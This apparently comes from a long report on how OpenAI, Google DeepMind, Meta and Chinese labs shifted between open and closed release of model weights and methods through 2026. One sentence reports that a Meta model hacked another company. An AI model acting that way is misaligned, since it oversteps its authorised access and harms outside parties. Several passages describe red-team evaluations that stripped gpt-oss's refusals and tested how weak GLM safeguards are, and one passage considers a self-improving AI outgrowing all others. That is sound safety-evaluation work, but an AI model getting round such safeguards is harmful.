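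On September 22, 2020, Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license GPT-3" in a way that "democratizes AI technology". OpenAI (2020) announced the license the same day without using the word "exclusive" and stressed that API customers would notice no change.

In Microsoft's exclusive license for GPT-3, "exclusive" referred to possession of the model. A Microsoft spokesperson, quoted in Gizmodo's *Microsoft Lands Exclusive License for OpenAI’s Astonishing GPT-3 Model*, said the license gave the company "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model". ETV Bharat's *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020), a reprint from MIT Technology Review, reported that only Microsoft could embed, repurpose and modify GPT-3 as it pleased, while other approved users could only send it text. The companies did not disclose the price or the full terms.

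Of OpenAI's reasons for offering GPT-3 through an API, only the need for money explains why its license to Microsoft was exclusive. Microsoft could afford to run the model, but so could Amazon and Google. Fear of misuse might explain sharing the model with one trusted partner, but not promising to withhold it from every other trustworthy one. The license probably also made it harder for OpenAI to give everybody the same rights later, because it had already sold them exclusively to Microsoft.

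### "The opposite of open"

Two days later, Musk wrote on Twitter that the deal seemed like "the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". CNN (2020) reported that other users also thought the deal contradicted OpenAI's aim of making its work accessible to all.

The first half of Musk's complaint is awkward because he had agreed in 2016 that OpenAI need not share its science. The second half is harder to dismiss because he had wanted to prevent a single company from controlling AI, and Microsoft, one of the world's largest companies, was now the only outsider that could modify what it called the most advanced language model in the world. According to the MIT Technology Review article, OpenAI had once seemed to offer a way of doing advanced research without relying on corporate or government money.

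The license did help spread the use of AI, as OpenAI could argue. Microsoft explained in *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models* that it had put GPT-3 into Power Apps, where people with no programming experience could describe a formula in plain language. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, worked with OpenAI to build Copilot, a programming assistant, on a descendant of the model. In Seger and colleagues' terms, the deal democratized the use of AI but not its development, which stayed with the two companies.

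Whether Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI depends on how much control its money bought. Michael Wetter, who leads corporate development at Microsoft, acknowledged at the trial that the company held approval rights over OpenAI's major corporate transactions, but said it had never rejected a request. That is weaker than capture, but an unused veto can still influence decisions because people tend not to propose what they expect to be blocked.

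The exclusivity lasted until April 2026, when Microsoft (2026) announced that its license to OpenAI's models would run through 2032 but become non-exclusive. OpenAI could now sell its products through any cloud provider, and Amazon quickly moved to offer them. The agreement gave customers a choice of sellers but did not commit OpenAI to publishing any weights.

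## Closed weights and unpublished methods: GPT-4 and after

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights, but its paper on the model gave the number of parameters, the structure of the network and the mix of web pages and books in the training text. EleutherAI and BigScience drew on that description when they built similar models. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld both the weights and these details.

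Keeping secret how a model was built affects different people from keeping its weights secret. A scammer who wants to write convincing emails needs the weights or an account, and learns nothing useful from the number of parameters. Details of how GPT-4 was built matter to laboratories with the money to train a similar model, and to researchers and regulators who want to evaluate GPT-4. OpenAI had defended the GPT-3 API partly on the ground that it could cut off people who misused the model, but that argument cannot justify secrecy about how it made GPT-4.

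### What OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report

A few sentences in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contain almost everything the company disclosed about making the model. GPT-4 is a Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and most language models use. OpenAI trained it to predict the next piece of text, using public and licensed data, then trained it further to favor answers that people rated highly. OpenAI wrote that it would give no further details about the architecture, including the model's size, or about the hardware, the amount of computing, the dataset or the training method.

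OpenAI was much more forthcoming about results. It listed scores on dozens of exams, including a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 placed around the top 10 percent of test takers, and published a long account of the risks it had found. It also described a way to forecast a model's performance before training it in full. Engineers trained small models using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing and fitted the curve *L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*, where *C* is the amount of computing and *L* measures how badly the model predicts text. The published graph shows that the curve accurately forecast GPT-4's result, but it gives computing only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers cannot tell how much computing the model took.

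Outsiders need the missing details to check a company's claims. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 had seen some of the exam questions during training, so it ran each exam again without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores. It also left out a well-known benchmark after finding parts of it in the training data. These were careful steps, but nobody without the dataset could confirm that OpenAI had caught every overlap. Ben Schmidt of the startup Nomic AI complained, in a post quoted by Fortune (2023), that OpenAI was disclosing "nothing" about the contents of its training set.

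The secrecy also hindered cyber-defense researchers. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) tried to infer GPT-4's size from the forecasting graph. Its estimate implied about 28 trillion tokens (pieces of text) of training data, twenty times the largest dataset anyone had reported. Without OpenAI's figures, the researchers could not tell whether the company had found that much text or their estimate was wrong.

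### Competition before safety

OpenAI attributed its secrecy about GPT-4's methods to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It did not rank these reasons, but Sutskever, then its chief scientist, did so within a day. He told Fortune that the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment". He ranked them the same way in a Verge interview (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*), saying that GPT-4 had been hard to develop and that many companies wanted to do the same thing. He said safety was less pressing for the moment, though he expected that to change as models grew stronger.

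This is good evidence because it was awkward for OpenAI to admit. Altman, however, gave safety as the main reason for the growing distance between commercial and open-source models, according to The Decoder.

The safety case for keeping methods secret is Alexander and Bostrom's argument that publishing them lets careless laboratories catch up with careful ones. But a laboratory that only wanted to protect its commercial lead would also keep its methods secret. To tell the two motives apart, one would have to look at what the laboratory does with its lead and whether it shares its methods with anyone who is not a competitor.

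OpenAI said that it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer before launch. It also planned to give further technical details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against "the scientific value of further transparency", but it did not name them or set a date.

Publishing the dataset would also have shown writers and artists whether OpenAI had used their work, and lawsuits over training data soon followed. OpenAI did not give this as a reason for withholding the dataset, though a company would be unlikely to do so in a technical report.

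### "Flat out, we were wrong"

Sutskever also told The Verge that "flat out, we were wrong" to open-source, because it made no sense to do so with something as potent as AGI would be (reprinted in Fortune, 2023). He predicted that within a few years everyone would find it obvious that open-sourcing AI "is just not wise", as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter that saw GPT-4 as the end of OpenAI's original charter.

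OpenAI had said something similar in February 2023, less than three weeks before the GPT-4 launch. In a footnote to *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it wrote that its original thinking about openness had been wrong, and that it had moved from believing it should "release everything" to working out how to safely share access to its systems and their benefits. It still expected to open-source some things. In the main text, OpenAI listed both its API and open-sourcing as ways to promote wider use, and argued that "democratized access" would decentralize power. The Decoder's *OpenAI's CEO says governments should be aware of AI training* took the post as a sign that OpenAI would continue to publish little about its models. But in the same post, OpenAI called for "great scrutiny" of every effort to build AGI and for sharing information about progress with the public.

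OpenAI never promised in writing to release everything, and in January 2016 Sutskever told the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. The openness he called a mistake in 2023 was therefore, at least in private, a temporary policy that had reached its end. He may have meant that the public expectation of openness was the mistake, or that even the temporary policy had been too generous.

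The competitive reason, however, had no basis in OpenAI's earlier public statements. On its early mission page, OpenAI had pledged not to keep information private for private benefit. In 2023 its chief scientist said the company was withholding information mainly to keep it from commercial rivals, which is hard to reconcile with that pledge.

### Google and DeepMind

Google became more secretive in the same weeks. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told staff in February that the company would share papers only after turning the work into products. Google's particular grievance was that a competitor had built ChatGPT on the Transformer design, which Google had published for anyone to use.

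Two years later Google DeepMind tightened the rules further. TipRanks' *Google's DeepMind Tightens AI Research Release amid AI Competition* summarizes a Financial Times report that the laboratory was holding some papers back for six months and requiring several approvals before publication, to keep its competitive edge. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* traces the change to 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain. Afterwards, teams working on Gemini, Google's commercial model, had more resources than research teams. DeepMind replied that it still shared a great deal with the academic world but acknowledged that its policy had changed.

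Six months is long enough to use up much of a result's commercial value in a field where rivals catch up within months, though many journals take longer than that to print a paper.

These accounts attribute Google's secrecy to competition and hardly mention safety. Google and OpenAI became more secretive at almost the same time, with different explanations, so the success of ChatGPT looks like the common cause. Safety concerns alone might have led OpenAI to be secretive about GPT-4, but Google's example suggests that OpenAI would have done so even without them.

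Secrecy also weakened the companies' appeal to scientists. OpenAI's founders had used publication to recruit them. At DeepMind, ITdaily reported, the new policy was a direct reason for some to leave. Three current and two former employees interviewed by Fortune (2026) attributed a later run of departures to several causes, including rivals' cash offers and low morale, but some researchers also felt that work on Gemini had displaced open-ended science. According to Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, companies were keeping private some research they might once have shared, which slowed the spread of ideas.

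### OpenAI's partial return to open weights

OpenAI considered releasing a new open-weight language model before it launched ChatGPT. On October 1, 2022, Altman wrote to the board that he wanted to release one with roughly GPT-3's ability that would run on consumer hardware, and to do it "before Stability or someone else does". The email became public in Musk's lawsuit and is reprinted in Willison (2026). Altman thought such a release would deter others from publishing models of similar strength and make it harder for newcomers to raise money.

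In the email, Altman proposed giving a model away to weaken competitors, whereas people usually assume that companies keep models for profit and give them away out of principle. The email also suggests that by then he did not think a model as capable as GPT-3 was too dangerous to publish, which is reasonable because BLOOM was already available. OpenAI did not release such a model for almost three years.

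In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model trained to reason step by step. R1 rivaled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to *Open-weight models* by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI had not published o1's training method. Eleven days after R1 appeared, a Reddit user asked Altman about releasing weights. He answered that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history here" and needed a different open-source strategy (Willison 2025). He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that a new strategy was not the company's highest priority.

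At the end of March Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight model within months, its first since GPT-2, according to Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* (2025). Experts quoted by Tech Brew (2025) attributed the decision to growing competition from open models, which attracted businesses that did not want to send sensitive data to someone else's computers. DeepSeek was probably not the whole explanation, since The Decoder points out that Altman had expected a close race between open and closed models as early as May 2023. But OpenAI then went more than a year and a half without releasing an open-weight language model, and changed course within weeks of R1.

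On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss. The larger has 117 billion parameters and the smaller about 20 billion, and *The Re-Opening of OpenAI* describes both as free to use and modify. They read and write only text. Each is a "mixture of experts", in which only some of the parameters are used for each word, so they need less hardware than their size suggests. In OpenAI's tests, the larger model came close to o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI sold to customers.

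OpenAI did not publish the training data or training code for gpt-oss, so the models are open-weight but not open-source, although the title of Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025) calls them open-source. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the models were hardly "open". Such limited disclosure was not unusual in the industry. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

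Altman told Fortune that the release would put AI "into the hands of the most people possible", which is close to OpenAI's language in 2015. He also wanted the world to build on open American tools based on democratic values. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, its strongest model, and kept it closed, so its return to open weights covered only less capable models.

OpenAI did not clearly go further toward open weights in 2026. Its release page listed nine announcements between early July and early November, and none describes an open-weight model. One offers 100,000 academic researchers free access to its most advanced models through ChatGPT. The offer is generous, but it leaves researchers who want to study a model's internals no better off than in 2020.

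### What a release adds to existing dangers

Whatever its motives, OpenAI could still have been right to fear publishing its stronger models. Researchers usually examine this by estimating a release's marginal risk, meaning the harm it would add, which OpenAI had weighed before publishing the full GPT-2. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists six points that anyone claiming such a risk should address. The table applies them to fraudulent emails as an example.

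| Matter to settle | Fraudulent emails as an example |
|---|---|
| The threat: who would do what with the model | A gang writes personal messages that trick employees into giving up passwords |
| The risk without open models | Gangs already do this by hand, with templates or with closed models |
| Existing defenses | Spam filters, login codes, staff training |
| Evidence of added risk | Whether an open model makes the gang's messages cheaper or more successful than its present methods |
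| How easily defenders could respond | Filters could judge senders and links, and ignore the quality of the prose |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Whether later models will also run the whole fraud, including the replies |

Showing that an open model can write a fraudulent email covers only the first row of the table. Kapoor and colleagues found that most of the studies they reviewed left out several of the steps, and concluded that the research was not yet good enough to say how much risk open models add. They judged the added risk low for finding software flaws automatically, where defenders can use the same tools, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, which open image generators had made easy to produce.

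The framework gives no clear answer for GPT-4 in March 2023, because OpenAI published no comparison between an open GPT-4 and what people already had. The company had good reason to be careful about releasing the weights, since no open model was nearly as capable. Publishing the training methods would have added risk mainly through other well-funded laboratories.

The GPT-2 episode had already shown that such comparisons can miss how many small steps add up to a dangerous model. A careful developer would therefore also ask whether the model exceeds a fixed level of danger, regardless of what others have released.

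### Training gpt-oss to be dangerous

OpenAI used both kinds of comparison before it released gpt-oss. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it, so testing only the version that refuses harmful requests would have shown little about the risk. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers instead tried to do what a capable attacker would do. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained it to perform as well as possible in biology, where it could also browse the web, and in cybersecurity, where it practiced on hacking puzzles.

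Even after this treatment, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI rated below "High", the level of danger at which its safety policy requires special safeguards. Compared with other open-weight models, it perhaps added a little in biology but did not substantially advance what was possible. OpenAI cited these results in deciding to publish.

This was a much better argument than OpenAI had offered for GPT-4 or GPT-2. The comparison with "High" set a fixed threshold, which keeps the baseline from creeping upward, and outside experts reviewed the method. Three doubts remain. OpenAI judged its own product while under pressure to release it. Attackers will have better training methods and tools in later years, but OpenAI had to decide in August 2025 and cannot recall the weights. And the comparison with other open models gave a modest result only because DeepSeek and others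 had published theirs.

The same test provides a real safety reason for keeping stronger models closed. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology as a precaution. A model at that level would fail the test that gpt-oss passed. Safety, which Sutskever had ranked behind competition as a reason in 2023, was therefore becoming more important, as he had predicted.

### Evidence from 2026

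The newest evidence concerns Chinese open-weight models, above all Z.ai's GLM series. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two of them on hacking exercises in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. Some exercises were short tasks at four levels of difficulty, and others were simulated networks that the model had to attack in many steps. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier, and its safeguards barely hindered the testers. The networks had no active defenders, so real targets would be harder to attack. AISI also warned that its results don't cover other kinds of ability.

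Other testers found the same combination of real ability and few safeguards. CAISI, the American government's AI testing center, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, could turn published fixes for a web browser into working attacks before the updates reached users.

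Measured against Kapoor and colleagues' list, this is stronger evidence than anything available in 2024, because the testers compared open models with closed ones of equal ability. The open models offer the same skill without monitoring, bans or refusals that last. But the tests measure ability, not attacks that people have carried out, and defenders can use the same models to find flaws first.

Z.ai seems to have taken the concern seriously. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that in August 2026 the company delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights to finish safety work. By mid-October Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model for hacking. A delay of at most a few months gives defenders some warning, as OpenAI had hoped in 2019, but the lab still releases the weights.

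### How long secrecy lasts

If an open-weight model matches a closed one after a few months, withholding the closed model's weights achieves little beyond that delay. The safety reason for withholding weights is therefore stronger when the delay is longer.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026), who writes about how language models work, counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first reached each open-weight model's score on an index of many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because no stronger open model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by 177 days.

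Raschka's figures for earlier models show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind closed models at its release in 2024, while DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. Open and closed models have both improved greatly, but the gap between them has stayed at roughly two to six months.

Other measures show longer gaps between open and closed models, especially in the abilities that worry safety researchers. Epoch AI put the overall average since January 2026 at four months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?*, which covers 17 benchmarks, suggests that the measures differ partly because developers can prepare for tests whose questions are public. Open models trailed by four to six months on those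 tests and by eight to ten months on private ones.

| What the tests cover | Measured by | Open-weight models trail by |
|---|---|---|
| Many abilities combined | Raschka, December 2026 | 93 days, or 177 for the best American model |
| Many abilities combined | Epoch AI, 2026 average | 4 months |
| Length of task a model can finish | Mozilla, September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Hacking | AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
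| Hacking | Barry, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |

AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders who can use the strongest closed models. If a hospital needs four months to find and repair the weaknesses that a new model could exploit, for example, a six-month lag leaves it two months to spare, but a three-month lag leaves it exposed for a month to attackers whom no company can cut off. The lag helps only if defenders have access to the closed models and use the time.

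Some commentators, including Uren (2026) in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, have argued that open models are now close enough behind closed ones to undercut the case for limiting a powerful closed model to chosen users. That goes too far, given that in April 2026 AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two closed models and could not say whether open models would match them as quickly. But the gap doesn't prove that secrecy works, because closed laboratories also have more money and computing power and would probably lead for a while even if they published their methods. Some American companies suspected that Chinese rivals had caught up by training on the answers of American models, but Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, concluded that such copying explained at most a small part of Kimi K3's strength. If so, keeping methods secret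 slows rivals less than the laboratories hope, since capable engineers can develop their own.

If secrecy delays others by only months, the safety reason for it expires. Once open-weight models have overtaken an old closed model, publishing its weights adds almost no danger. When OpenAI published the weights, size and structure of gpt-oss, a stronger model than GPT-4, it could also have released GPT-4's weights, or at least a description of the model, at little risk, but it did neither. The remaining reasons for secrecy are unrelated to safety, such as protecting methods still in use, avoiding lawsuits over the training data, or having no commercial reason to publish.

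## Labs that promised open weights

Some of OpenAI's competitors came much closer than OpenAI to promising open weights, and they promoted themselves by criticizing its secrecy. Meta went further than any other large American company, then stopped, then started again. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave reasons for most of these changes, and his reasons changed with the policy.

### From OPT to Llama 2

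In May 2022 Meta announced OPT-175B, a language model the size of GPT-3, under a headline about "democratizing access" to such models. Meta's researchers complained that hardly anyone outside a few companies could study a large language model directly, which made it harder to find out why these models produce biased or false text. They published their training code and a logbook of the problems they had while training the model on 992 graphics processors. Anyone could download the smaller versions. Meta gave researchers the access it had promised, but it limited the full model to approved researchers in universities, governments, civil society and industry, under a license that barred commercial use to limit misuse.

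In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA on similar terms. Meta had trained fairly small models on more text than usual, and the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests at less than a tenth of its size. Labs without large computing clusters could therefore study it. The weights leaked a week later, and the models' small size made the leak matter more. Few people could have run a leaked copy of OPT-175B, but by mid-March the programmer Georgi Gerganov had the smallest version of LLaMA running on a laptop, and a Stanford group had turned the same version into a passable chatbot for less than $600.

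Meta sent takedown requests to sites that spread the leaked files but stood by its policy of approving users case by case. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had weighed the risks. Six weeks later, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download and, in most cases, use commercially. Zuckerberg said that more developers could build on an open model and that more people could find and fix its faults. Meta had probably also learned from the leak how much useful work outsiders would do on its models for free.

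The Llama 2 license required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to ask Meta for permission, which Meta could refuse. A startup that later grew past the limit could keep using the model, so the clause affected only a handful of companies that were already very large. The month Llama 2 was released, Zuckerberg told investors that if a company like Microsoft, Amazon or Google was going to resell Llama, Meta should get part of the revenue. A court filing that became public in 2025 showed that Meta did take a share of revenue from companies that hosted its models.

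Within days of Llama 2's release, the Open Source Initiative objected that Meta's license was not open source because it discriminated between users and forbade some uses. Meta continued to call Llama open source.

### Zuckerberg's commercial argument in 2024

In January 2024 Zuckerberg said that Meta's long-term aim was to build general intelligence and "open source it responsibly". This was the closest Meta came to OpenAI's founding sentence, and it was firmer about sharing the technology itself. But that April he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that he had not committed to releasing everything, and that Meta would stop open-sourcing if a model's abilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible.

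In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, alongside Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters and came close to the best closed models. He made the usual case that open models benefit the public, but he also explained at length why giving Llama away was good for Meta. Apple's control of the iPhone had cost Meta money and blocked features it wanted to offer, and he did not want Meta to depend on a rival's AI in the same way. He expected that if many companies used Llama, outsiders would improve it, as they had improved the Linux operating system. Meta had already saved billions of dollars by publishing its server designs, because suppliers then built to them. He also argued that AI was so competitive that publishing any one model would give away little advantage. Finally, he wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business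 model", so giving Llama away did not reduce Meta's income as giving away GPT-4 would have reduced OpenAI's.

A commitment made for a stated commercial reason is in one way easier to trust than one made from goodwill, because outsiders can check whether the reason still holds. Meta had a motive to publish weights as long as it sold advertising instead of AI and had no lead to protect. Zuckerberg was describing Meta's position in 2024 and did not suggest it would be permanent.

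He argued that open models cause fewer accidents because more people examine them. He expected governments and large institutions to counter deliberate misuse because they have more computing power than criminals running the same models. He thought withholding weights would do little to stop China because its spies could steal a file that fits on a thumb drive.

Meta also revised its license several times, loosening some terms and tightening others:

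| Model | Who needs a separate agreement | Training other models on its output | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Companies with over 700 million monthly users | Forbidden | A list of banned uses |
| Llama 3, April 2024 | Same | Forbidden | Also a "Built with Meta Llama 3" label |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Same | Allowed, if the new model's name begins with "Llama" | Similar label and banned uses |
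| Llama 4, April 2025 | Same | Same as Llama 3.1 | Also no license for people or companies based in the EU |
| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Nobody | Allowed | Few; a standard open-source license |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Hosting companies above a revenue limit | Unclear | Label; no military or critical-infrastructure use |

*Llama Community License Agreement*, on the terms-tracking site ConductAtlas, summarizes the Llama 3 license. Meta described the Llama 3.2 license grant as "worldwide", but from that version on it withheld its image-handling models from anyone based in the European Union. Meta had blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. The Llama 4 terms, preserved in the database ScanCode LicenseDB, still let Europeans use products that others had built on the models. Both released Llama 4 models handled images, so a French company could not legally build on either.

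### Second thoughts, 2025–2026

Llama 4 disappointed many developers, and Meta previewed the largest version, Behemoth, but never released it. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group that became Meta Superintelligence Labs.

In a July 30, 2025 memo called *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that the benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, should reach the world as broadly as possible. But he added that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because of new safety concerns. Like OpenAI before him, he had moved from promising to share the technology to promising to share its benefits.

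The same day, he told investors that his thinking had not changed much, since Meta had always kept some models back. It had indeed withheld Voicebox, a speech generator, in 2023 for fear of misuse. But he added that some new models were too big for most outsiders to run, so publishing them might mainly help competitors. A year earlier he had written that publishing a model gave away little. Meta was now spending far more on AI and hoped to lead, so it had more to lose by publishing.

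On April 8, 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Lab, without releasing the weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, though Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include new open-source models. The newsletter article *Life After Llama* described the launch as a pivot away from open weights.

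In July, Meta added a paid tier for developers who wanted to use Muse Spark 1.1 in their own software (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.1*). The strongest part of Zuckerberg's 2024 argument no longer applied, because Meta now sold access to AI models and would lose customers by giving away its best one. Nobody outside Meta can tell how much this mattered relative to safety when it closed Muse Spark, but an outsider would have predicted the decision from Zuckerberg's own reasoning.

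### "The Future is for Everyone"

Zuckerberg changed course again on August 10, 2026. In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he promised that the company would "resume releasing some open source models soon", now that its new laboratory was "up and running". This suggests that the pause was partly organizational, although in 2025 he had cited safety and competitors.

On the same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the larger Muse Spark. Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommended it for private documents and coding on one's own machine, and noted its Apache 2.0 license, a standard one for open-source software. Meta also said it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) suggested that Meta was trying to regain momentum after falling short of OpenAI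 and Anthropic, and that openness gave it a political argument for government support.

Zuckerberg told Axios that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing. In the essay, he builds a theory of safety on this concern. Many researchers hope to make a superintelligent AI benevolent, but Zuckerberg thinks no single AI could be, because people want incompatible things and it would have to favor some of them. He argues that safety must come from many people having powerful AIs that serve their different goals and hold one another in check, as people and institutions do now.

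He illustrates this with a lawyer. One person with a superintelligent lawyer would win cases they ought to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now, when the richer side often has better counsel. Similarly, one person with a superhuman hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. He points out that widely used open-source software has proved more secure because more people look for its flaws, and that Hugging Face staff had recently used open models to patch vulnerabilities after a security incident.

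Zuckerberg is more tentative about biological weapons. He writes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, though there is little history to judge from. He would rather control physical materials and speed up approval of treatments than restrict knowledge.

This is close to the argument OpenAI's founders made in 2015, but they imagined many AIs of about equal strength. Zuckerberg insists that defenders must always have more resources than attackers. Defenders would run the same models on more computers and sometimes have better models. He also wants companies to give the American government unfinished versions of new models so that it can strengthen critical systems before the public gets them. This advantage for defenders answers part of Bostrom's objection that attack can be easier than defense, but it also means that power would not be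 evenly distributed.

Several steps in the argument are still weak:

- **Speed.** Everyone may get the superhuman hacker on the same day, but a hospital that runs old software cannot repair it that day. Government access to unfinished models helps only if somebody passes on the repairs in time.
- **Biology.** Zuckerberg would adjust the strategy if harmful examples began to emerge, but by then Meta could not recall any weights it had published.
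- **Equality.** Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and sell extra computing power by auction. If both sides in a lawsuit have the same AI lawyer and one side can pay for a thousand times as much work from it, the old imbalance returns.
- **Self-improvement.** He concedes that an AI improving itself on a fraction of the world's computers might become more powerful than everyone else combined. His remedy is for the leading companies to reserve most of their computing for people's own goals, so the balance would depend on voluntary choices by the few companies he does not want to be in charge.

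Zuckerberg also argues that billions of people will use AI agents only if they trust them, so if billions do use them, the problem of aligning AI with individuals' interests will have been solved. But people also use products because they are attractive or hard to avoid. Billions use social networks, including Meta's, that many of them complain about. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, reported that one of Meta's models had hacked another company days before the essay appeared.

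### "A terminal to the king's computer"

Even if wide access does make people safer, it matters what they have access to. *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, a reply on Jeremy Daly's website, makes this point in the heading "A terminal to the king's computer". Meta offers people an agent that runs on Meta's machines, so Meta would have the same powers over them that OpenAI had over users of the GPT-3 API. A balance of power is supposed to let people check one another, but a person can't check someone whose permission their own power depends on.

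The reply also accuses Zuckerberg of offering a false choice between an elite controlling superintelligence and Meta distributing it. Without accepting either alternative, governments could regulate risky uses, require independent audits, make companies liable for harm or pay for public research.

Meta's reliance on advertising strengthens the objection. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the letter and none of "advertising", which had brought Meta $59.36 billion in a quarter. Zuckerberg describes an agent that plans recipes for his daughter to bake and orders the ingredients. A company that sells advertising has an interest in which shop the agent chooses. He promises an agent aligned with its user's goals and "not our company's", but the user would have no way to check. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts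 Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* judged the future he described to be "primarily good for Meta".

Roy Austin, formerly Meta's vice president of civil rights, granted in Austin (2026), *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality*, that Zuckerberg's essay is at first glance a refreshing contrast to other executives' pessimism. Zuckerberg also offered two remedies. One is a private mode in which even Meta could not see what people tell their agents. Axios noted that Meta's current policies let it train on nearly every interaction with its assistant, although it had recently added an incognito mode. The other gives Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review each release against them. That spreads the decision among a few more people, but Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the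 directors.

Open weights are Meta's best answer. The objection about the king's computer does not apply to Muse Glimmer, because people can run it on their own machines. The strength of Zuckerberg's argument therefore depends on which models Meta publishes.

### Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open

On October 12, 2026, Meta released Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full as closed models. *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026) reports that the Full version finished two points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on an index of many tests and beat it on some long programming tasks. *Meta Introduces Muse Wonder AI Model To Enable Advanced Agent Tasks* (Faridi, 2026) links the release to Meta's efforts to earn subscription income outside advertising.

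Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Wang cited security and performance. Some evidence supports the security reason. Meta could not rule out that Muse Wonder Full, without safeguards, reaches its high-risk threshold for chemical and biological threats. With safeguards, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower. Some of the safeguards are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs on Meta's computers, and they would not be included with the weights. The model's trained refusals would not last either, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss had shown. However, Meta's subscription plans would have led it to the same decision, so the decision is not evidence of which reason mattered more.

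On October 15 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) says that a future for everyone includes the freedom to run advanced models at home. The model has 816 billion parameters, which take up 816 gigabytes even at one byte each, and Meta ran it on two linked Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory between them, so most people will use it through a hosting company.

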